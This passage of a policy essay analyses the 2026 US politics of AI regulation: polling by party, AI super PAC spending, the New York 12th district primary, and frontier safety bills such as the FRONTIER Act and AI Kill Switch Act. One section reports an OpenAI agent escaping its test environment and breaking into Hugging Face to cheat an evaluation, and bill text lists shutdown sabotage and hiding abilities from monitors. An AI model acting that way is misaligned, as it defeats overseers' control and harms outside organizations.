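This history closely resembles the AI debate in several ways. Senators had different reasons for the 95 to 0 vote, as they did for the 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws, and the parties later split on climate anyway. The main objection in 1997 was that other countries, above all China, would carry on without limits, and opponents of AI rules make the same argument now. Some prominent Republicans also held out against their party on climate. John McCain supported tradable permits as the party's presidential nominee in 2008, but two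 years later few Republican candidates would have dared to. This history is a reason not to rely too much on Thune's remark about guardrails, or on polls in which Republican voters are as worried about AI as Democrats.

The comparison with climate change fails partly because the industries have behaved differently. Oil, coal and car companies spent much of the 1990s funding groups that cast doubt on climate science, which gave Republicans who opposed limits a steady supply of arguments. In AI, the heads of the leading labs are among those raising the alarm, so the president and his allies have offered two explanations that are hard to reconcile. Trump blames Democrats for what he calls a hoax, while Vance and the investors who agree with him see a scheme by the labs to get regulations that suit them. A Republican who trusts business more than government could easily dismiss an environmental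 group's warning, but may find it harder to dismiss one from a company whose shares are in their retirement account.

The costs to voters are different too. Limits on carbon raise the price of gasoline and electricity, which gave opponents an easy issue in Carmines and Stimson's sense. A law requiring a handful of companies to test their most powerful models would have no visible effect on household bills. Opponents would have to argue that it threatens something else voters value, and the stock market is a likely candidate. The Los Angeles Times column points out that much of the strength of the American economy now depends on AI, and that index funds, which hold many people's pensions, will soon own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulation that frightened investors could cost ordinary savers money, including many who had wanted the tests.

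## What voters want and what elections reward

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted more regulation of AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll by a progressive research project, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation had grown by six percentage points since the previous December. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers an October survey of 2,545 adults that the network ran with The Washington Post and Ipsos. Democrats were more worried than Republicans on every question in the table, by margins of 13 to 30 percentage points.

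| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator Research |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 | ABC News |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 | ABC News |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | ABC News |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
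| Oppose a data center in their community | 81% | 58% | 23 | ABC News |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 | ABC News |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | ABC News |

The party gap is 13 points on wanting more regulation but 26 points on thinking that the federal government does too little of it, although the two opinions are nearly the same. Trump runs the federal government, so some Republicans who want stricter rules may have been reluctant to criticize it. The widest gap is on economic inequality. Like policing, which came up in the survey of state legislators, it was something the parties argued about long before AI.

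Party is still a weak guide to what any one voter thinks. Among 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, guessing that everyone considers AI bad for society would get 90 people wrong. Guessing that Democrats say bad and Republicans say good would get 86 wrong, only about 4% fewer. Party doesn't help at all in guessing whether someone thinks AI needs more regulation, because most people in both parties give the same answer. For members of Congress, guessing by party reduced errors by 40% to 60%, based on the NOTUS count of their statements.

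People's use of AI at work differs by party even less than their opinions do. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used Gallup's panel of American workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap was too small to distinguish from chance after they adjusted for education, and it reversed when they also adjusted for occupation and industry. Democrats more often have jobs in which people use AI.

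Bloom and Makridis detected no party difference in fear of losing a job to AI through 2025, but by the first quarter of 2026 a gap of 4.2 percentage points had appeared, and differences in education and occupation didn't explain it. A gap that small in a single quarter could close again, but it is also what one would expect to see first if beliefs about AI were starting to follow party while habits were not.

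### Opinions on severe harm

The AP-NORC survey came closest to asking about loss of control. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, and Democrats gave more weight to the environment. But respondents may have understood "human control" differently, with some thinking of a system that resists its makers and others of an insurer's software that rejects claims before a doctor sees them.

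Small changes in a poll's wording can make the public look very worried about AI or fairly calm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Two weeks later, only 33% of respondents to an ABC poll saw a high risk of human extinction. The two results are consistent, since someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still be concerned about it.

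CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted in mid-September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. These views did not closely follow party. Respondents preferred to slow AI down. Very few wanted to stop it altogether, because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. It may be impossible to slow down and stay ahead of China, but the survey asked about these goals separately, so respondents did not have to choose between them.

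### When people have to choose

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) showed pairs of hypothetical AI regulations to 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either government or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally, giving eight possible designs. People chose the proposal they preferred from each pair, then rated both. The researchers varied the features at random, which let them measure how much each one affected people's choices.

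Safety mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. These figures slightly understate the preference, because both proposals in many pairs had the same aim. If the pairs were random, about six in ten people chose the safety proposal when the two aims differed. The gaps on who should be in charge, and at what level, were about a quarter as large.

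Americans, Britons and Germans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. Left-right ideology made no difference to which designs people chose or whether they wanted AI regulated. People's preference for safety depended more on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was and how much they expected it to affect them.

This is good evidence that the accelerate-regulate axis need not match the left-right axis, but it isn't a test of American parties. The ideology result pools seven countries, and the left in Brazil or India doesn't have much in common with the Democratic Party. Americans made up a seventh of the sample, so a party effect among them could disappear in the average. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so people who chose "safety" were not necessarily thinking about frontier models. People with high incomes, a good education and professional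 or managerial jobs cared less about safety than everyone else, and they are also the people most likely to become legislators or political donors.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. The survey combined a national sample with larger samples from five Republican states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and Michigan. The institute has campaigned against preemption, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, although several respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry.

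Two of the survey's questions concern safety in the narrow sense. In the national sample, 69% of voters supported major fines or penalties for a company whose AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% supported them for a company whose system gave instructions to a terrorist. Support was also 70% when a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, but only 43% when a system gave a student bad study help. Voters seem to want penalties for catastrophic harm as much as for harm to children, which gets far more political attention. However, it is easier to support a fine for sabotage that has already happened than a law that makes a company delay a product because of a disaster that may never come.

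Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which they told each respondent a hypothetical candidate's party and one policy the candidate supported: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. They measured the effect as the share of respondents who became more likely to vote for the candidate minus the share who became less likely. Both Trump and Harris voters rewarded candidates who supported liability. Supporting limits on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, even among Republican voters, but Republican voters in Democratic states liked candidates who supported those limits.

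The two researchers advise readers to treat these reported changes of vote with caution. A respondent who knows only two facts about a candidate will give each a lot of weight, but in a real election the same person also knows the price of groceries and the candidate's views on immigration.

### How much AI weighs in a vote

When respondents have to rank issues, AI comes near the bottom. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to pick their two most important issues from a list of 16. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, while 46% picked the cost of living as one of their two. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites research from the same month by David Shor's firm Blue Rose Research, which surveyed more than 6,000 people. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other.

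Five months later, exit polls seemed to show that the issue mattered to far more voters. In NBC's exit poll on November 3, 23% of voters called it "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. Some of the rise may be real, because the public warnings from AI researchers and the argument over Trump's "hoax" came in September. But most of it probably comes from the change in question, since a voter can call any number of things a major factor but can have only two top issues. According to CBS News (2026), whose exit poll used a similar question, roughly nine in ten voters considered government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Asked to name a single most important issue, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second.

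Reporters have described the subject of the NBC question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* presents the 23% and 33% as answers about data centers, while the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* presents the 56% as answers about AI and data centers together. Either way, the figure groups together people who can't sleep because of nearby cooling fans, people whose electricity bills have doubled, people who expect to lose their jobs to software, and people who think a future model could kill everybody.

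The best indication of who is in that 56% comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, which let people explain in their own words why they opposed data centers. The researchers who ran it report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that respondents cited environmental damage most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%) and utility costs (10%). Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Safety concerns can only be part of that 13%, since the category also includes people who simply dislike technology companies.

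The combined question can also understate concern about safety, because some people who called AI crucial may live nowhere near a data center and fear loss of control, and the total doesn't count them separately. To measure how much safety matters to voters, a pollster would have to ask about data centers and catastrophic risk separately and have people rank them. Lundgren and Tallberg's method would work better still if respondents chose between pairs of candidates who differed on safety tests, taxes, abortion and party. Researchers could then see how many people would give up something else they wanted to get the tests.

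### Who won votes on it

Opposition to data centers helped Democrats in November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed having one in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and those who did mainly voted Republican anyway. They agreed with the Democratic candidate on the issue but didn't think it was important enough to change their vote, which is an example of issue bundling.

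The August survey found a similar pattern before the election. Among people who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to choose the Democrat after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey can't show that data centers changed votes, because many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centers and some of their supporters may have adopted their candidate's view.

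Politicians who change position late may get little credit for it, as happened in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" and then announced during the campaign that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and beat him. One race is limited evidence, though, especially when Trump's approval rating was 38%, the lowest for any president at a midterm, and voters were angry about prices. Democrats would have gained seats in 2026 even if data centers had not been an issue.

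Voters are also almost evenly split on which party they trust more with AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September poll by The New York Times and Siena in which 42% trusted Republicans more and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. They led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 points among those under 30.

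Other pollsters got much lower numbers for both parties. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. ABC's figures were 26%, 19% and 49%. Only 18% of respondents in the Times and Siena poll didn't name a party, probably because, unlike the other two, it didn't offer an explicit "neither" option.

This is the strongest polling evidence for the complaint that neither party speaks for people who worry about AI, but it has two weaknesses. The questions are about handling AI in general, so a voter who wants faster development may distrust both parties as much as one who fears catastrophe. And most voters in the CBS exit poll didn't have a favorable view of either party, so "neither" may reflect how Americans feel about politicians more than how they feel about AI. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts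 from outside government and the industry to regulate AI.

### Campaign money as a reward and a threat

Only 12% of voters want less regulation, so few would punish a candidate for supporting AI rules. But donors can take the role of the committed opponents in the earlier example of the hundred voters.

The donors mainly use super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, and Brockman alone gave $25 million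 early in 2026. That money is Brockman's own, although headlines often treat Leading the Future as OpenAI's.

Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety fund the network, according to NDTV Profit. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

The method resembles that of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which supports friendly candidates in both parties and attacks unfriendly ones. In 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat who lost a Senate primary. A group like this is trying to influence other politicians, so it doesn't need to change voters' minds about its issue. Suppose a super PAC spends $8 million to defeat one sponsor of an AI safety bill, and 99 other members of Congress who were thinking of sponsoring it then decide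 against it. The group has spent about $80,000 for each of those 99 members.

Such a threat works only if the other politicians believe that the money caused the defeat and that nobody would help them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both AI networks were sending signals to politicians. Leading the Future was signaling that it would target those who push for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First was signaling that they could count on help.

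### The New York 12th district

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary to replace Representative Jerry Nadler in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Pro-safety groups spent more than twice as much supporting him, about $19 million, of which about $15 million came from Public First. Micah Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

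The race was a poor warning to others. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and he had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, so the result doesn't show that Leading the Future's ads decided the race. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Leading the Future spent $8 million and would still face a supporter of the law it disliked.

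The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of the seat. Calvin has an obvious interest in that account. The $19 million in support for Bores could also explain his rise, and the two effects are hard to separate.

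Public First didn't get what it wanted either. Kovacevich thinks the group hoped to boast that it had elected a prominent champion of AI regulation. Lasher used his victory speech to tell both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment". Those are all worries about AI other than safety, though his support for the RAISE Act suggests that he cares about safety too.

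Leading the Future also lost support from donors because of the race. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

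Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his race for the state senate in the same week as the New York primary. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had campaigned against the influence of AI super PACs. This was only one state senate race, but it could show Republicans who want to regulate AI that they can politically survive defying the president on the issue.

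### What the win rates hide

After the November election, both networks claimed success. Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported, 41 (85%) had won, with two races still undecided. Of the 17 that Public First supported, ten (59%) had won. These win rates show almost nothing about how the money affected the results.

Most House districts are safe for one party. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. If its ads have no effect, it will win about 43 of 48 races. Under the same assumption, a group with five safe candidates and 12 in even races would win about 11 of 17. These mixes of races are hypothetical, but the totals are close to the two networks' actual results, even though the calculation assumes that spending changed no outcomes.

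Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and many of its candidates had little record on AI. Its largest spending in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In the closest races, most Republicans with support from either network lost, as one would expect in a year when Republicans lost most close races. A better test of the spending's effect would compare each candidate's result with forecasts made before the spending began, and would give most weight to contested primaries, where a few million dollars can make a large difference.

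A winning candidate may not vote the way a donor hopes, either. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of the Leading the Future network, wants "federal guardrails" and says that AI "could also destroy our kids". The network also spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulation. Money spent on a safe seat can still buy donors a hearing from the person who holds it, which may be all they expected.

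### Why the totals differ

Estimates of what the two networks spent run from $50 million to $117 million, mostly because people counted different things at different times.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $50 million | 35 elections up to late June: about $22 million from groups against strict rules and $28 million from pro-safety groups | Rogelberg, from Transformer's count of federal filings |
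| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign | Stan, from the writer Molly White's tracker |
| At least $117 million | $63 million by Public First, according to the group, and at least $54 million by Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |

The June total is consistent with White's larger one, since more primaries and the general election were still to come. The $38 million gap between the two later totals is harder to explain. White's figure leaves out state races, such as the one for governor of Florida, and a group's own figure may also include staff, polling and advertising that names no candidate. The New York totals differ because the $27 million in Rogelberg's headline includes every pro-safety group, while the total of about $23 million covers only Public First and Leading the Future.

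Announcements of money raised are even less reliable. Leading the Future said at one point that it had $140 million committed, but donors don't always pay what they commit, as Brockman's change of mind showed. It finished the campaign with a little more than $20 million in the bank.

By any of these counts, the side that wants more regulation spent at least as much as its opponents, which is unusual for a fight over regulating an industry. Both sides spent far less than the year's largest spenders. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election.

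### Whether safety was on the ballot

There is some evidence that the money gave safety a place in the election. It made Bores, a state legislator little known outside New York, a national figure because of an AI safety law. Public First also helped elect people who know the subject. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the vetoed SB 1047 and other AI legislation, won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who had a leading role in Colorado's AI law. The group also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, a safety concern in the strict sense. If Congress takes up legislation on frontier models next year, the few members who have already negotiated AI laws could have disproportionate influence.

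Voters rarely had a choice between a candidate who supported safety rules and one who opposed them. In Manhattan the two leading candidates agreed on the RAISE Act, and in safe seats the result was settled before the ads ran. Where AI did decide votes in November, the issue was usually data centers, which neither network exists to stop. NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI" funded mostly by technology money. In that sense the spending was largely a contest between two parts of one industry over how much regulation it should accept. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator who won re-election in Georgia, did mention extinction in his victory speech, but to complain about "tech titans" who build bunkers for themselves while warning everyone else.

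Industry money on the safety side also hurts that side, because it lends support to Vance's "Trojan horse" charge. A Republican who wants to vote against mandatory testing can now truthfully say that an AI company helped elect some of the people proposing it. Public First could reply that without its money, only one side could have threatened legislators with campaign spending. Both points are true, but a legislator with no strong view about frontier models may remember the accusation more easily than the reply.

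The two networks also need different things from Congress. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the results that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Opponents of a safety law therefore need only 41 senators to block it, or 34 if Trump vetoes it. They can lose most of the competitive races if enough senators in safe seats still listen to them.

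## Which safety concerns reach Congress

By early December 2026, neither chamber had voted on any of the leading bills on severe harm from advanced AI, so opponents had not yet needed the 41 senators who could block a safety law. The claim that neither party stands for safety depends on how far these bills got and what stopped them.

A proposal usually starts as a public statement and then becomes a bill, which may attract cosponsors from the other party. A committee can hold a hearing on the bill, then amend it and send it to the floor at a meeting called a markup. Votes in both chambers and the president's signature follow. Any member can introduce a bill without permission, but the later stages use time that the majority's leaders control, so they are better evidence of what a party offers.

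| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to all frontier development | Irreplaceable, a campaign group | Stop work on the most advanced models | Public statement |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (D) | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist | Planned bill |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them | Talks, with no public text by mid-September |
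| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Bill in both chambers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Let Homeland Security order a shutdown | Sponsors from both parties |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Require review by the National Security Agency before release | Sponsors from both parties |
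| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require published safety plans, audits and incident reports | Sponsors from both parties |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Require Energy Department tests before release | Sponsors from both parties, possibly a hearing |
| Data center electricity rules, in a construction permits bill | Capito (R) and others | Protect households from higher power costs | Senate vote of 73 to 25 to take up the bill |
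| Take It Down Act | Members of both parties | Prohibit publishing intimate images without consent | Law since 2025 |

The last two rows are for comparison. Concern about fake nude images has led to a law, and concern about electricity costs has reached the Senate floor as part of a larger bill. The safety bills had allies in both parties but then waited in committee.

Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3 will die, and its sponsors will have to start again. Republican representative Jay Obernolte said in late November that Congress could still pass a bipartisan AI package this year because major pieces had cleared committees and were waiting for the House floor, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act does not seem to be one of those pieces, since LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, lists only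 its referral to committees on the day Obernolte introduced it.

### Voluntary and compulsory tests

Trump has also acted on safety, signing an executive order on advanced AI security on June 2, 2026. The order directs agencies to develop a framework through which companies can give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under the order, the framework does not authorize any mandatory license or permit, MeriTalk reports, so a company can decline to give access and still release its model.

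Even a voluntary program was a change for this administration. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. Until then, officials had mostly dismissed the national security risks of AI and concentrated on displacing state safety laws. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The administration used an existing power to block particular models, but it would not create a general requirement to submit models for testing.

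Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again after major changes. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that would help someone mount a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. The company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, so a slow review could delay a release by about two months at most.

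Gottheimer thinks private testing organizations are useful to developers but lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government. The review he proposes is aimed at misuse by people, though, so a model that tended to resist its operators could pass if it was no help to a terrorist.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, introduced in September 2025, also covers loss of control. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department within 90 days, mandatory for models above a set amount of training computation. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine for refusing at no less than $1 million a day. Marsha Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026, giving the bill a second Republican and a subcommittee chair on the Commerce Committee, where the Senate had sent it. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested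 her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, but predicted opposition from the AI industry. Trackers differ on what happened next. The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists a hearing in a committee other than Commerce, while LegisLetter shows no action after the first referral.

Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". On this question, Hawley, a Republican who investigates existential risk, and the president, who calls the subject a hoax, are closer than their language suggests. Both accept that the government should examine frontier models, but they disagree about whether a company may refuse.

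### What the Hugging Face breach changed

In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent, software that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. It was trying to cheat on an evaluation, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), from Rep. George Whitesides's office. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations in three incidents during cybersecurity tests.

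Before the breach, politicians who warned about loss of control were mostly describing something that might happen one day. The breach gave them an easily told story with a victim and a date. In Carmines and Stimson's terms, it moved part of a hard issue closer to being an easy one.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21, and two days later members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* presented the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to the breach too.

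Members began drafting both bills before the breach was disclosed. The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, eight days before the disclosure, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from early June. The breach gave members a much better argument for the bills.

It also exposed a gap in one of them. Under the Kill Switch Act, Ted Lieu's bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems or cut off particular users. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, such as

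1. a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down,
2. unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage,
3. a system hiding its abilities or actions from those monitoring it, or
4. a system pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend.

Once the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order a slowdown or a shutdown. The company could ask it to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying an order would cost the company up to $20 million a day.

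These powers would probably not have applied to the July breach. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. OpenAI's critics could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which an agent loose in another company's systems has left. But the bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI had not yet released the model, so the model had earned nothing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt.

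Reviews before release, as in the Gottheimer-Lawler and Hawley-Blumenthal bills, would also come too late for an accident during development. The FRONTIER Act does better because its duties start when a company begins training a frontier model and cover internal use, so the company would have to report a loss of control in a laboratory to the government.

The breach did not move any of these bills to the next stage. In August, Lieu told CNBC that continuing hacks by rogue agents made it urgent to pass his bill that year. In mid-September, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, said he saw no solution that would get a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The same article reported that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch. Speaker Johnson said that companies could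 "self-police". Thune and Klobuchar were still negotiating, but Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the Senate talks would let the industry police itself. OpenAI was the most supportive company. "Safety legislation" could therefore mean two quite different things in September, depending on who used the phrase.

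### Pauses and bans

The most restrictive proposals have the narrowest support. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review of coming bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists sponsors for it only on the Democratic side. AP reports that some Republicans have joined Democrats on proposals to slow AI down, but such proposals can fall far short of a ban.

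The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The ban's scope depends on whether a system must meet every criterion or only one. If one is enough, the agent that broke into Hugging Face would already count, and the ban would cover models that companies have now. If a system must meet all of them, companies could develop much more capable models before the ban applied.

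Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsored the ban, plans a separate bill on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. It would prohibit models capable of this until a list of federal safeguards is in place. Employees who deployed unauthorized systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

Outside Congress, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in the first week of December to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow legislature time to write good laws. But Congress would have to pass the pause first, and Johnson's objection that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China would apply to even a short one.

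People who want a pause can support some elected politicians, including a senator with a national following, but they do not have a party, since Democratic leaders have not adopted the position. Downs's model predicts this for a view near the end of the scale, and advocates of most strong positions are in the same situation. The complaint about representation is stronger for milder proposals, such as compulsory tests and audits, which most voters and members of both parties support.

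### The FRONTIER Act and the second question

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these milder proposals. Obernolte, who chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The duties it places on companies grow with their size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

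| Who | Threshold | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
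| Very large developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Keep a licensed outside organization on hand to assess its safety measures continuously |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by helping someone build or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. This list matches the safety concerns in the strict sense almost item by item.

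The outside organizations would judge whether a company has reduced a model's risks enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh them. This standard may be weaker than it sounds. If the assessors compared averages, they would pass a model with $5 billion in expected benefits and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $1 billion. Whether such a model passed would depend on rules that a new Commerce Department official would write and on who estimates the benefits.

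If an assessor concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could conflict with the shutdown power that Lieu and Moran want to give to Homeland Security.

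A voter who wants safety tests could support most of this bill, but it would also determine whether states may go further.

The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have imposed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but expected it to do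 more harm than good as written because of its effect on state laws.

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July was narrower. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how companies and people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. In an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the narrower clause and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. The institute wants audits for all frontier developers.

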